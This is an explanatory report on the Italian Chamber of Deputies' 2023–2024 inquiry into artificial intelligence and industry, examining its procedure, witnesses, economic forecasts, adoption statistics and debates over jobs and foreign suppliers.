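# The Italian Chamber of Deputies' inquiry into artificial intelligence and industry, 2023–2024

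## How the inquiry was set up and carried out

The Chamber of Deputies (Camera dei deputati) is the lower house of the Italian Parliament. Between August 2023 and April 2024, its Tenth Standing Committee, which deals with productive activities, trade and tourism, held an inquiry into the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for Italian business. The Committee heard 82 witnesses, including Google, Microsoft, the main employers' federation and four trade unions. On 24 April 2024 it approved a 37-page concluding document, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), which the Chamber printed as Doc. XVII n. 6. By then the European Union had almost finished its general law on AI, and the Italian government had approved its own AI bill the day before.

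### The procedure and its legal weight

A fact-finding inquiry (*indagine conoscitiva*) is an ordinary way for an Italian parliamentary committee to gather information. Rule 144 of the Chamber's Rules allows a committee to open one on any matter within its field, with the agreement of the President of the Chamber, and to invite anyone who may have something useful to contribute. The committee cannot compel anyone to attend, take testimony under oath or demand documents. Those powers belong to committees of inquiry under Article 82 of the Constitution, which have the same powers and limits as the judiciary.

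The third paragraph of Rule 144 provides for a final document reporting what the committee has learned. Approving this document does not change the law or instruct the government. A committee that wants to give the government political direction passes a resolution under Rule 117, and one that wants new law has to work on a bill. The proposals in Doc. XVII n. 6 are therefore suggestions, and neither Parliament nor the government had to act on them or reply.

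Committees often hold such inquiries. The Tenth Committee had closed another in May 2023 with *Made in Italy* (Camera dei deputati, 2023). On 28 September 2023, nine days after the first hearing on AI and industry, the Chamber's labour committee opened an inquiry into AI and work, according to its concluding document, also published by Camera dei deputati. For some months, two committees of the Chamber were both collecting evidence on how AI would affect Italian jobs.

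### The decision and the eight aims

The Committee's bureau, in which every parliamentary group has a representative, agreed on the inquiry on 2 August 2023. The Committee formally approved it the next day in a five-minute sitting. According to the bulletin of Camera dei deputati (2023), the chairman, Alberto Luigi Gusmeroli, reported that the President of the Chamber had consented, then proposed the programme the bureau had agreed. Nobody asked to speak. The Committee later described the decision as unanimous.

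The programme opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and then turns to Italian firms, most of them small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) that sometimes lack the skills to manage AI. It sets eight aims:

1. to give an overall picture of how Italian industry applies AI;
2. to describe the opportunities, difficulties and risks of bringing AI into firms' production processes;
3. to survey the rules in force and propose suitable new ones, simplifying where appropriate;
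4. to establish how far, and in what ways, AI can become strategic for the growth of businesses;
5. to assess the main obstacles to the competitiveness of Italian firms, given the digital gap that still affects them, SMEs above all;
6. to identify uses of AI that can support trade, crafts and tourism;
7. to consider redirecting money from the PNRR, Italy's EU-financed recovery plan after the Covid-19 pandemic, towards firms' spending on innovation, AI included;
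8. to assess how new global developments affect the adoption of AI by businesses.

The seventh aim, which concerned the PNRR, was the closest of the eight to an actual spending decision, but the Committee leaves it out when it goes through the aims again in its conclusions. Outside the opening list of aims, the plan appears only once in the concluding document, as a comparison for the size of a productivity estimate.

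### The calendar

The Committee first set itself a deadline of 30 November 2023. It held 37 hearings on four days between 19 September and 3 October, 15 of them on the last day. After a six-week gap, it held seven more on two days in November. On 29 November, it extended the deadline to 1 March 2024. It held the remaining 38 hearings on ten days between 30 January and 21 February, and approved its text nine weeks later.

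The Committee counted 17 sittings, 82 hearings and 88 speakers. (The published list shows 16 dates; two sittings on one day would explain the difference.) Witnesses handed in 43 written submissions at the hearings and sent nine more afterwards. The Committee also asked for written evidence from bodies it had no time to hear and received 12 contributions, bringing the total to 64. For many of the witnesses who submitted nothing in writing, the transcript is the only record of what they told the Committee.

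The sitting of 6 February 2024 gives an idea of how much time witnesses had. As Camera dei deputati (2024) reported in that day's bulletin, it ran from 14:15 to 15:05 with the vice-chair, Ilaria Cavo, presiding, and the Chamber showed it on its web television channel. The first witness was Giuseppe Di Franco, chief executive of the Italian technology group Lutech, who spoke by video link. After his presentation, Emma Pavanelli, a Five Star Movement deputy, made some remarks and asked for clarification, and Di Franco replied. The founder of the firm Digital Angels came next and took questions from Pavanelli and Cavo. Enrico Zio, appearing for the company Datrix and the Politecnico di Milano, got no questions. The three hearings averaged less than 17 minutes each, including introductions, which is enough for a prepared statement and an answer or two but leaves very little time to test a figure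 or a forecast.

### Two moving subjects: generative AI and the AI Act

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. The kind that writes text uses a large language model, which learns to understand and produce language from very large amounts of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in November 2022, but the programme of August 2023 does not mention generative AI. The concluding document presents it on the first page as the development now affecting citizens and firms. The Committee's explanation is imprecise in places. It attributes generated images and music to large language models, although image generators generally use other techniques, and it counts the Internet of Things (networked sensors and machines) among the tools of AI. Many of its industrial examples, such as predicting when a machine will need repair or spotting defects with a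 camera, involve older forms of machine learning that firms were using well before ChatGPT, so it is useful to check which technology each promise concerns.

The other subject that changed during the inquiry was the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which imposes stricter obligations on riskier uses. *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, 2024), a briefing of 25 January 2024 by the research offices of the two houses, summarises the text. The law bans some practices outright, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, most have few duties or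 none, and separate rules cover general-purpose models. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021. When the Committee opened its inquiry, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had each fixed a negotiating position. They reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, so the first 44 witnesses spoke before the terms were agreed and the other 38 spoke after. The European Parliament voted for the law on 13 March 2024 (Creatori di Futuro, *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro*), three weeks after the last hearing, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May. In a text dated 24 April, the Committee still expected final adoption "in April 2024", a forecast that had been reasonable in January.

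### The witnesses

Camera dei deputati printed the names of all 82 witnesses by date, without grouping them. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type of witness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Leonardo, Fastweb, Lutech |
| Academics and research bodies | 24 | National Research Council (CNR), Italian Institute of Technology, professors from Pisa, Siena and Bologna |
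| Business and sector associations | 14 | Confindustria, Confimi, the music industry federation FIMI |
| Unions and managers' bodies | 5 | CGIL, CISL, UIL, UGL, Federmanager |
| Independent professionals | 5 | Three lawyers, a communications trainer, a labour economist |
| Think tanks and foundations | 4 | I-Com, ASTRID, Italian Institute for Privacy |
| Institutional witnesses | 4 | The data protection authority, the Ministry of Culture, a member of the European Parliament, a member of a Council of Europe committee |

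A few witnesses fit more than one category. Zio, for instance, counts here under companies because of Datrix, but is also a professor at the Politecnico. Reclassifying them would not change the general picture, in which companies and researchers together make up 50 of the 82 witnesses.

Most of the companies sell software, cloud services or advice. Exceptions include the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space and the bank AideXa. Seven of the companies are American technology groups: Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Amazon Web Services. No small manufacturer, shop or hotel is listed under its own name. The firms whose slow adoption of AI most worried the Committee were represented only by associations, if at all. Online retail had several representatives, but tourism, which is in the Committee's title and in the sixth aim, had no association of its own on the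 list, and neither did crafts.

The larger gaps are on the public side. In its programme, the Committee had promised to hear the competent ministries, the relevant independent authorities, the European Commission, the European Parliament, international organisations and consumer associations. Brando Benifei came from the European Parliament, and Marco Bellezza sat on the board of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, but nobody appeared for the European Commission. The only independent authority on the list is the Garante, which supervises data protection, and the only ministry is Culture. The ministry in charge of industrial policy is missing, which is odd for an inquiry into industry. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) are also missing, although the Committee names both in its conclusions as possible supervisors of AI.

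The Committee wrote that it had heard consumer associations, but none of the 82 names belongs to one. A consumer association may have been among the 12 contributors that only sent written contributions, whom the Committee does not name, but that would still not be a hearing. The Committee's sentence closely follows the programme, so it may simply repeat the categories listed there.

### The concluding document

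The text has six parts. A seven-page preface covers the procedure, the witnesses and the market. Eight pages cover opportunities by sector, from logistics and energy to steel, tourism and law, and four pages cover risks. Two shorter parts discuss policies, one for seizing the opportunities and one for containing the risks. The seven-page conclusion collects most of the proposals and quotes Leonardo da Vinci, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

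The document is hard to use as evidence because it rarely names the witnesses whose testimony it reports. The Committee normally gives the title of a published study it relies on, but it usually reports testimony by writing that something "emerged" during the inquiry, or that "some" of those heard held a view. The Politecnico di Milano's AI observatory, which supplied market data, is a rare exception. The pages on aerospace describe a large new satellite factory without naming the company behind it, though Thales Alenia Space was on the witness list. Readers need the transcripts and written submissions to find out how many witnesses supported a proposal and whether they had a commercial interest in it.

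Towards the end, it also becomes harder to tell the witnesses' views from the Committee's. In the part on policies for seizing the opportunities, the Committee writes that during the inquiry people *had hoped for* AI lessons from primary school onwards. In the conclusions, it expresses this hope in the present tense, as its own. Other ideas appear in the conclusions without earlier discussion, including an AI platform for local medical care under the national agency for regional health services, a subject well outside industry and trade. Deputies may have added these late, but the printed text records no amendments or debate. It also gives no vote count, and the word "unanimous" refers only to the August 2023 decision to open the inquiry.

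*DdL Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (AssoSoftware, 2024) dates the cabinet's approval of the AI bill to 23 April 2024, the day before the Committee approved its finished text. The text therefore came too late to shape the government's draft, and it doesn't mention the bill, which later became Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025. The bill went first to two Senate committees, so any influence the text had on the later stages would have had to come through the Senate first.

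## The studies and figures behind the economic case

The Committee's economic case draws on a survey of the Italian AI market, some long-range forecasts and two studies of people using AI at work. The survey gives the best picture of Italy at the time. The two big forecasts, €312 billion and €329 billion, come from studies that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, both witnesses in the inquiry, had helped to produce or paid for. The €329 billion forecast probably covers more than AI.

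### The Italian market in 2023

The market figures come from *Contributo dell'Osservatorio Artificial Intelligence all'Indagine Conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), which Politecnico di Milano's AI observatory submitted on 31 January 2024. The observatory collects data from firms that sell or use AI in Italy. It valued the Italian AI market at €760 million in 2023, 52% more than the year before, and attributed 90% of this to large companies. SMEs and public bodies shared the remaining €76 million about equally, which implies that all of Italy's SMEs together spent roughly €38 million on AI. The Committee repeats the percentages but does not calculate this amount.

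It also omits how the spending was divided. Data analysis and forecasting made up 29% of the market, systems for interpreting text 27% and recommendation systems 22%. Generative AI made up 5%, again about €38 million. The observatory attributed this small share to wrong answers, high development costs and uncertainty about the AI Act, among other things. The 52% growth the Committee reports was therefore mostly in older kinds of AI.

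Other estimates of the market were lower. Antonio Perrucci of the ASTRID foundation, whose written evidence the Chamber published, cited a figure of €570 million from the trade association Anitec-Assinform, a quarter less than the observatory's. He also advised some caution about estimates of the world market. The Committee reused several passages of his submission but left out this advice. It puts the world market at $407 billion by 2027, growing by 37.3% a year. The study behind the €312 billion forecast gives the same growth rate but a 2027 market of $645 billion.

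### How many firms were using AI

According to the observatory, 61% of large firms and 18% of SMEs had an AI project in 2023, including experiments. The share of SMEs had risen by three percentage points in a year, and adoption overall had barely changed, so the extra spending came mainly from firms that had already started. Generative AI was at a much earlier stage. Some 17% of large firms had projects under way, but only 3% had any in the execution phase, and 2% of SMEs had started one.

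Official statistics show far less use. Reuters' *Italian firms using AI double in a year but still small minority* (2025) gives the figures of Istat, the national statistics institute, for firms with at least ten employees: 5.0% used some form of AI in 2023. Small firms dominate that population, so it should be nearer the observatory's 18% for SMEs than its 61%, but it is less than a third of the lower figure. Counting experiments explains some of the gap, and differences in sampling may explain more. The inquiry received two further estimates from companies, and the four sources are hard to reconcile:

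| Producer | Firms covered | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istat | At least 10 employees | Use of some form of AI | 5.0% |
| Osservatorio Artificial Intelligence, Politecnico di Milano | SMEs | At least an experiment | 18% |
| Strand Partners, for Amazon Web Services | 1,000 firms surveyed | Adoption of AI | 23% |
| Ambrosetti, with Microsoft | 108 survey responses | Use of generative AI | 51% |
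| Osservatorio Artificial Intelligence, Politecnico di Milano | Large firms | At least an experiment | 61% |

The Committee mixes these sources without telling the reader. On one page, it writes that about one large Italian firm in two has tried AI, that 70% of those report productivity gains, and that adoption "falls" to 18% among SMEs. The first half of this comparison comes from Microsoft's *Audizione nell'ambito dell'indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2023) and the second from the observatory. Four pages later, the Committee puts the share for large firms at 61%.

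The 70% figure comes from a survey in *AI 4 Italy* (2023), a study by the consultancy The European House – Ambrosetti in partnership with Microsoft. According to its summary, more than 70% of firms expected generative AI to raise productivity, but Microsoft told the Committee that 70% of the firms that had tested it had already obtained gains. The Committee then attributed the gains to AI in general and applied the figure to large firms, although only 54% of the respondents had more than 250 employees.

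### The €312 billion forecast

Ambrosetti also supplied the estimate that generative AI could add €312 billion a year to the Italian economy. The consultancy built it from a European Commission database that describes work by sector, occupation and type of task. The method has four steps:

1. Ambrosetti gave each of 18 types of task a productivity gain of 0%, 10%, 30% or 50%. Work needing strength or dexterity got nothing, teaching and care got 10%, writing and sales 30%, and accounting, gathering information and customer care 50%. These ratings came from case studies, published research and conversations with interested parties.
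2. It averaged the gains for each occupation, giving more weight to the tasks that take up more of the job.
3. It assumed an adoption rate of 78%.
4. It scaled the result up to the whole economy.

The 78% in the third step is the share of survey respondents who had used generative AI or planned to within about two years. More than a third of them had not yet started. Ambrosetti acknowledged that the sample did not represent Italian business, in which large companies make up 0.1% of firms, and that firms using AI do not use it in all their processes. Its model nevertheless assumes that smaller firms will catch up with the sample and that AI will spread through all their processes.

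The €312 billion figure also assumes that everyone works the same hours and that the economy absorbs all the extra output. Ambrosetti gave an alternative, which the Committee leaves out, in which output stays the same and Italians work 5.7 billion fewer hours a year. It expected the real outcome to be a mixture of the two.

Real estate's contribution to the gain looks wrong. It is €71 billion, the largest of any sector, from a starting value added of about €142 billion. That would be an increase of 50%, but the highest productivity gain Ambrosetti calculates for any sector is 26.7%, in finance. At that rate, real estate would gain only €38 billion. The chapter on the model does not explain the difference. In addition, much of the value added that national accounts record for real estate is rent, including the notional rent of people who own their homes, and chatbots do not increase the rent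 a home yields.

Ambrosetti called the €312 billion estimate a *limite massimo*, an upper limit, and Microsoft repeated this in its own conclusions. The Committee took its passage on the estimate almost word for word from Microsoft's evidence. It kept "up to 18%" and the condition of extensive adoption, but dropped the explicit statement that the figure was a theoretical maximum. It also kept Microsoft's description of the figure as "about 1.5 times" the PNRR, where Ambrosetti had written 1.6.

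The Committee took its argument about ageing from the same study, which projects that Italy will have 3.7 million fewer workers by 2040, a loss of €267.8 billion in value added at present productivity. The estimated €312 billion gain from generative AI appears to roughly cover this loss, but the loss figure assumes that nothing else improves. For the period to 2030, Ambrosetti calculated that ordinary investment would offset 3.4 points of a 7.5-point fall in GDP, a correction the Committee does not mention.

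### The €329 billion forecast

The Committee writes that if AI adoption continues at its recorded pace, the extra value for the Italian economy could reach €329 billion by 2030, "over 15% of GDP", but it gives no source. The figure comes after the Politecnico's market data, so readers will naturally attribute it to the Politecnico. Perrucci made that attribution in evidence dated 7 February 2024, and the Committee's wording closely follows his. The Politecnico observatory's own pages on the market and on adoption contain no such forecast.

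Amazon Web Services named the source of the figure in its evidence of 15 February, also published by the Chamber of Deputies. It came from a study the company had commissioned from the consultancy Strand Partners, published on 1 February. According to the evidence, Italy could add €329 billion if it kept up its current level of *digital* adoption until 2030, which was €78 billion more than the previous year's forecast.

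Subtracting the €78 billion from the €329 billion gives €251 billion, the headline figure of Public First's *Unlocking Italy's Digital Potential*, an earlier study for the same client. In that study, Public First estimated the value of meeting the European Union's Digital Decade targets for 2030. It modelled basic digital skills, business software, cloud computing and big data as well as AI, and attributed 55% of the potential to cloud computing, which Amazon Web Services sells. The €329 billion therefore appears to be an updated estimate for digital technology as a whole.

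The European figures support this reading. Amazon announced that AI could add €600 billion to Europe's economy, raising the total impact of "tech adoption" from €2.8 trillion to €3.4 trillion. The Committee quotes these figures too, again without a source. If Strand Partners calculated the Italian estimate the same way, AI would account for only the €78 billion increase, less than a quarter of what the Committee attributes to it.

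### Why the percentages do not match

The Committee pairs €312 billion with 18% and €329 billion with "over 15%", so the larger amount has the smaller percentage. Dividing each amount by its percentage gives an economy of about €1,730 billion in the first case and at most €2,190 billion in the second.

The discrepancy arises because the Ambrosetti study uses "GDP" loosely. GDP is the value added of all producers plus taxes on products, less subsidies, so it is larger than value added. The study's 18.2% is growth in value added. Elsewhere, the study gives €129 billion as 7.5% of Italy's value added in 2022, which implies a total of €1,720 billion and is consistent with the 18.2%. But it also describes the €312 billion gain as 18.2% of GDP, while putting one point of GDP at about €21 billion. At that rate, €312 billion is just under 15% of GDP, and €329 billion is 15.7%.

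Ambrosetti estimated an annual gain from generative AI at nearly full adoption, without giving a date. The Amazon figure appears to cover a whole range of digital technologies by 2030. The two forecasts are close when expressed with the same denominator, but this is a coincidence, and neither confirms the other.

### Evidence from people at work

The Committee also cites two studies of the effects of using generative AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, working with Harvard Business School and Boston Consulting Group, tested 758 of the firm's consultants. They randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it. Across 18 tasks, such as devising and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster. Those who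 started below average improved their scores by 43%, compared with 17% for the rest, so the Committee describes AI as a "leveller of skills".

The researchers had chosen those 18 tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. They also set a business problem that they expected it to get wrong, which required consultants to combine figures with interview notes. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points *less* likely to solve it correctly than those without it. The title's "jagged frontier" refers to the way AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The Committee cites the title but omits this result, which would have been useful to firms deciding where to trust the technology. Newer models have moved the frontier, so the 19-point gap is not a measure of current error rates.

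The other study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023), followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Those with the assistant resolved 13.8% more chats an hour. Perrucci's evidence to the Chamber of Deputies included a fuller summary, which said that agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. The Committee cited the average gain without the detail about novices. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 reports a higher average gain of 15%, along with small declines in quality among the most skilled agents.

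These studies are much better evidence of cause and effect than a forecast, though each covers one employer and neither concerns Italian SMEs. Ambrosetti's model assumes a 50% gain for customer care, but the support study found less than a third of that. Later tools may well do better than the early one it tested, but in 2023 the measured effect gave little support for the 50% assumption.

The World Economic Forum survey cited on the same page of the concluding document is weaker evidence because it only records opinions. In the survey, 94% of chief economists expected significant productivity gains in high-income countries within five years, but only 53% expected them in low-income countries, according to Perrucci's footnote.

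### Slips in the printed text

Some errors in the figures would have been easy to catch. The Chamber of Deputies valued European online retail at €89 billion in 2021 and €899 billion in 2022, a tenfold rise in a year, most likely because the first number lost a digit. A ranking of supercomputers puts Finland fourth with "half a billion" operations a second, ahead of Italy with 460 million billion, so Finland's figure has evidently lost a factor of a billion. The Committee also expects a $42 billion computer market growing by 8% a year to reach $117 billion within a decade, but at that rate it would reach about $91 billion. None of these numbers supports a proposal, but the errors suggest that nobody checked the figures closely before the vote.

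### What happened to adoption afterwards

AI use among Italian firms rose quickly after the inquiry. According to Istat figures reported by Reuters, 8.2% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 16.4% did in 2025, more than three times the 2023 share. The rise began from a low base. In 2024 Italy was behind France and Spain, and Germany was at almost 20%, according to Reuters' *Just 8% of Italian enterprises using AI, many people lack digital know-how* (2025).

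Amazon Web Services told the Committee that Italian firms were on course for 75% AI adoption by 2030. Reaching that from Istat's figure of 16.4% would take growth of about 36% a year, well below the rate in 2025, when adoption doubled. The target is not absurd if any use of AI counts as adoption. Ambrosetti's €312 billion figure depends on much more extensive use, because its model assumes that adopting firms use AI in every process.

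The gap between large and small firms also persists. Bank of Italy research, summarised by Fondazione Pirelli, found that adoption was strongly related to company size, along with exporting and capacity for innovation. Small changes in the Politecnico's percentages for large firms deserve some caution because Osservatori Digital Innovation's *AI Adoption in 2024* used a sample of 107 large Italian firms for its work on generative AI and strategy. With a random sample of that size, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

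Ambrosetti, now called TEHA, later repeated its €312 billion forecast but extended the horizon to 15 years, and assigned €122 billion of value added to SMEs (TEHA, 2024). An 18.2% gain over 15 years is about 1.1% a year. That is much less dramatic than the forecast the Committee printed, though it would still be a lot for a country whose productivity has hardly grown in decades.

Minsait's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale in Italia 2025*, another study with Ambrosetti, put the possible gain at €115 billion, based on 63% of large firms using AI or intending to. That is 3.2% of Italian firms' total turnover of about €3.6 trillion. Turnover counts the same goods again each time one firm sells them to another, so the €115 billion cannot be compared directly with the €312 billion of value added.

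## What witnesses said about firms, jobs and foreign suppliers

The big economic forecasts depend on small firms adopting AI, which few had done by 2023. Witnesses mostly blamed this on a shortage of skills. The employers' federation Confindustria did not expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while the union confederation UIL expected unemployment to rise. Both unions and researchers worried about dependence on foreign suppliers. The Committee took up proposals on all three subjects without estimating the cost of any of them.

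### How testimony entered the text

Several passages in the concluding document come from written submissions that it doesn't credit. UIL (2024) asked for a permanent forum at the Ministry of Labour to identify the risks of AI for the labour market. The Committee used UIL's description almost word for word, but made the forum interministerial. When the Committee asks in its conclusions whether AI will produce poor or good jobs, it repeats a sentence from *Audizione presso la X Commissione* (2024), an unsigned union submission, probably from CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation. The advice that firms must plan to retrain their staff for AI comes from Giuseppe Italiano, a professor of computer engineering at Luiss, a private university in Rome, whose evidence Camera dei deputati published.

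Parliamentary documents can include witnesses' statements that no one has checked, and some witnesses keep track of what was accepted. *Impatto IA nel mondo del lavoro* (2025), by the builders' association Ance, lists the association's proposals that the Chamber's labour committee had accepted, including incentives for SMEs and protective equipment with built-in AI.

This testimony is good evidence of what an organisation wants and what problems its members report, but weaker evidence about the future or about what a witness's own products can do. Academics have interests too: Italiano recommended more training and described the AI courses at his own university. Enrico Zio, who appeared for Datrix, was its scientific director, according to Camera dei deputati.

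### Why small firms were slow to adopt AI

Confindustria told the Committee that it spoke for the firms that would use AI. It named low awareness, a lack of skills and the danger of rigid rules as the main obstacles. It wanted more technical graduates and basic digital skills for everyone, including humanities students. It suggested running awareness campaigns through existing innovation hubs and competence centres, and measuring the results. It complained that the government's committee for updating the national AI strategy had no members from industry.

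Italiano called the lack of digital skills an emergency. He cited the European Union's digital index, in which 46% of Italians aged 16 to 74 had basic digital skills, compared with an EU average of 54%. Italy ranked 25th of the 27 member states in 2022. A year later it ranked 24th with the same 46%, because Poland's result had worsened. The Committee repeats the 46% but leaves out the EU average. The figure also includes pensioners and students, so it is only a rough guide to the skills of employees. Italiano also said that about 1.5% of Italian graduates studied information and communication technologies, compared with 4.2% in the EU, which is more relevant to firms' hiring problems.

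Some owners may not have thought that AI concerned them. The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale, a foundation that studies digital technology and sustainability, presented a 2023 survey of Italian entrepreneurs in slides published by the Chamber of Deputies. In the survey, 71% expected AI to have a strong impact on Italian SMEs, but only 38% expected one on their own firm. The slides do not give the sample size. If the result is representative, training courses and tax credits will not reach many firms unless someone first shows the owners a use for AI.

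The Committee's clearest industrial example is predictive maintenance. Sensors record, for instance, a machine's vibration or temperature, and software estimates when a part will fail so that the firm can replace it before production stops. According to a study by the Politecnico di Milano and Google, which sells AI services, this can cut downtime in metalworking by 10%. The gain in output would be much smaller. If a machine stood idle for 5% of its scheduled hours, the cut would reduce that to 4.5%, and the machine would run about 0.5% longer. That could be worth a lot in steelmaking, where stoppages are very expensive, but little in a small workshop.

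Italiano gave two examples from small firms. A manufacturer forecast demand to manage its stock, and a software company trained a model to find likely bugs in its code. He named neither firm and gave no figures for the savings.

The Committee also describes how AI could help SMEs that never install it themselves. Much of the cost of assessing a loan application is the same whatever the size of the loan, so banks find small loans less attractive. If AI makes the assessment cheaper, banks can afford to lend smaller amounts. This is plausible, but the Committee does not estimate how much lending would increase.

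### The remedies for small firms

The Committee proposes tax credits, vouchers and direct grants for firms with strategic innovation projects, including ones that retrain workers or reduce environmental damage. *Audizione presso la X Commissione* had complained that Industria 4.0, Italy's earlier programme of investment incentives, supported firms without conditions and failed to produce the necessary leap in innovation. The Committee's conditions partly address that complaint, but it does not set amounts, eligibility rules or a test of whether a project would have gone ahead without the subsidy.

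It also gives the subsidies two purposes that may conflict, which are to help ordinary SMEs use AI and to develop Italian AI companies that can compete globally. The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale expected Italian SMEs to be mainly users of AI services. If a furniture maker spends its tax credit on a subscription from an American supplier, the subsidy increases both AI adoption and dependence on foreign suppliers.

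The Committee wants AI lessons from primary school, a compulsory AI course in every degree and more permanent university posts for specialists. Children who started primary school in 2024 will finish secondary school around 2037, well after the forecasts end in 2030 and 2033. Retraining adults would work sooner, and the Committee suggests a public-private pact to tell small employers about courses and improve the skills of older and less qualified workers. It also wants programmes linking SMEs with universities and start-ups, and support for university spin-offs that bring research to market.

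None of these proposals draws on the PNRR, although redirecting its money to firms was the inquiry's seventh aim. The Committee does not explain the omission. At least one witness, the second-largest union confederation, CISL (2024), had suggested that competence centres financed by the PNRR could help firms comply with the AI Act.

Separately, the government issued Decree-Law 19/2024 in March 2024, assigning €6.3 billion of PNRR money to Transizione 5.0, a tax credit for digital investments that also save energy. The Committee's April 2024 text doesn't mention it. After slow take-up, the government cut the allocation to about €2.5 billion in late 2025. The deadline for meeting the PNRR's targets passed on 31 August 2026, so the question in the Committee's seventh aim is now closed.

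### Whether AI will reduce the number of jobs

The Committee reports four views on employment without saying who held them:

- AI could take over many tasks, especially monotonous ones but also some intellectual work.
- Past technologies changed how people worked and what skills they needed more than they changed the number of jobs.
- Italy's population is ageing, and machines could do some of the work of people who retire.
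- AI will create new occupations, and training can limit unemployment among people who have to change jobs.

The list does not predict outright that there will be fewer jobs, although the Committee had received such a prediction from UIL. UIL wrote that some companies would be unable to retrain the workers affected and that the number of people without work would gradually rise. It argued that new occupations would not reverse this because the economy needs only so many data scientists, programmers and security experts. This reasoning leaves out jobs that higher productivity might create elsewhere, for instance if cheaper products increased sales.

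UIL's example was banking, where employment fell 5% between 2018 and 2022, from 278,152 to 264,132, and the number of branches fell 17.4%. UIL attributed the losses to digital banking and mentioned chatbots and automated financial advice. But ChatGPT appeared only at the end of this period, and customers moving to ordinary online banking could explain many of the closures. The figures show that digital technology can accompany job losses over several years, but they don't isolate the effect of AI.

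All four union confederations, including UGL, testified on 7 February 2024, but their forecasts differed. CISL thought the effect on jobs would depend on people's choices. It asked for an individual right to AI training, consultation before employers use AI to manage staff, and an assessment of the mental strain that AI might add to work. *Audizione presso la X Commissione* concentrates on the quality and location of jobs. It warns that without an industrial policy, multinationals would decide where the good jobs went. It is especially concerned about SMEs, crafts, retail and tourism, where it expects platforms to push down wages.

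Confindustria did not believe that AI would take jobs away, though it expected some roles to grow at the expense of others and thought it was too early to know which. It supported its case for retraining with the study of customer-support agents. That study measured productivity, so it doesn't show how many people firms will employ. According to the concluding document of the labour committee's inquiry, Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), the OECD and the International Labour Organization both found in 2023 that generative AI was more likely to automate parts of jobs than to eliminate them.

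In its conclusions, the industry Committee calls for stronger bargaining power for workers, so that they share in the savings from AI. The likely source is an OECD report, since this and the surrounding recommendations match the labour committee's later summary of that report almost word for word. The industry Committee does not name the OECD, so a reader could easily mistake the passage for a concession to the unions.

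The Committee gives some of its most specific figures on automation in the part on opportunities. It writes that about 40% of transport and logistics jobs in southern Europe are exposed to automation, and that generative AI could automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time. It adds that film post-production will gradually need fewer people. The Committee mentions none of this in its paragraphs on employment, which are in the part on risks.

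### The argument from ageing

The Committee expects 2.3 million more pensioners by 2033 and writes that machines could do work equivalent to 3.8 million jobs by then, but it gives no source for either number. Together, the numbers suggest that automation would make up for the workers lost to retirement.

The increase in the number of pensioners is a poor measure of how many workers Italy will lose. That increase is the number of new pensioners minus the number who die, so more than 2.3 million people could retire. Young people entering work would replace some of them. The Committee's projected fall in employment, 3.7 million fewer workers by 2040, is a better measure. If the decline were even from 2023, employment would be about 2.2 million lower by 2033.

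Second, 3.8 million is still 1.6 million more than 2.2 million. Taken at face value, the figures imply that machines could do work equivalent to 1.6 million jobs for which there would be no shortage of people. Higher output could absorb this surplus, and firms may not automate everything they can, but the Committee states neither assumption.

Third, the work AI saves has to match the work that retiring staff did. "Equivalent" jobs add together fractions of many people's tasks, such as a fifth of an accountant's week and a tenth of a nurse's, but a hospital that loses a nurse to retirement still needs a nurse. AI can ease the effects of ageing where it saves time in occupations that are short of staff, but the Committee would have needed figures by occupation to show how much.

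### What the labour committee concluded

The Chamber's labour committee finished its hearings in June 2024 and approved its own text on 19 March 2025. It advised against alarmist forecasts and gave priority to training, the subject its witnesses had raised most. Like the industry Committee, it saw automation as an opportunity for an ageing country, but it did not base this view on a comparison of two totals.

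Camera dei deputati records several ideas from the labour committee that go further than the industry committee's. The labour committee considered special income support for vulnerable workers who might lose access to the labour market because of AI. It reported a suggestion that firms should have to train their employees to qualify for public investment funding. It also warned that SMEs might struggle to pay for the experts they need to comply with the AI Act, leaving their workers less protected than those in large firms. It wanted to revise the legal tests for employment because AI systems now closely control the work of some nominally self-employed people.

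The government's AI bill, which Parliament was already examining, provided for an observatory to monitor AI's effects on work and promote training. This partly met the demand for a permanent forum, but the unions wanted more. CGIL objected in *Disegno di Legge 1146* (2024) to the wide powers the bill delegated to the government. The industry and transport committees heard all four confederations again on 6 May 2025, according to Camera dei deputati, and CGIL (2025) insisted on a negotiating role for unions and employers. The proceedings in Senato (2025) describe the bill as a starting point, with measures on work, welfare and the pension system to follow.

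### Who controls the AI that firms use

The Committee is concerned about foreign suppliers because, it writes, very few companies offer commercial AI services and none of them are European. If firms build these services into their production, AI becomes a "middle layer" between one step and the next, and whoever controls that layer can stop the process. SMEs are too small to develop replacements.

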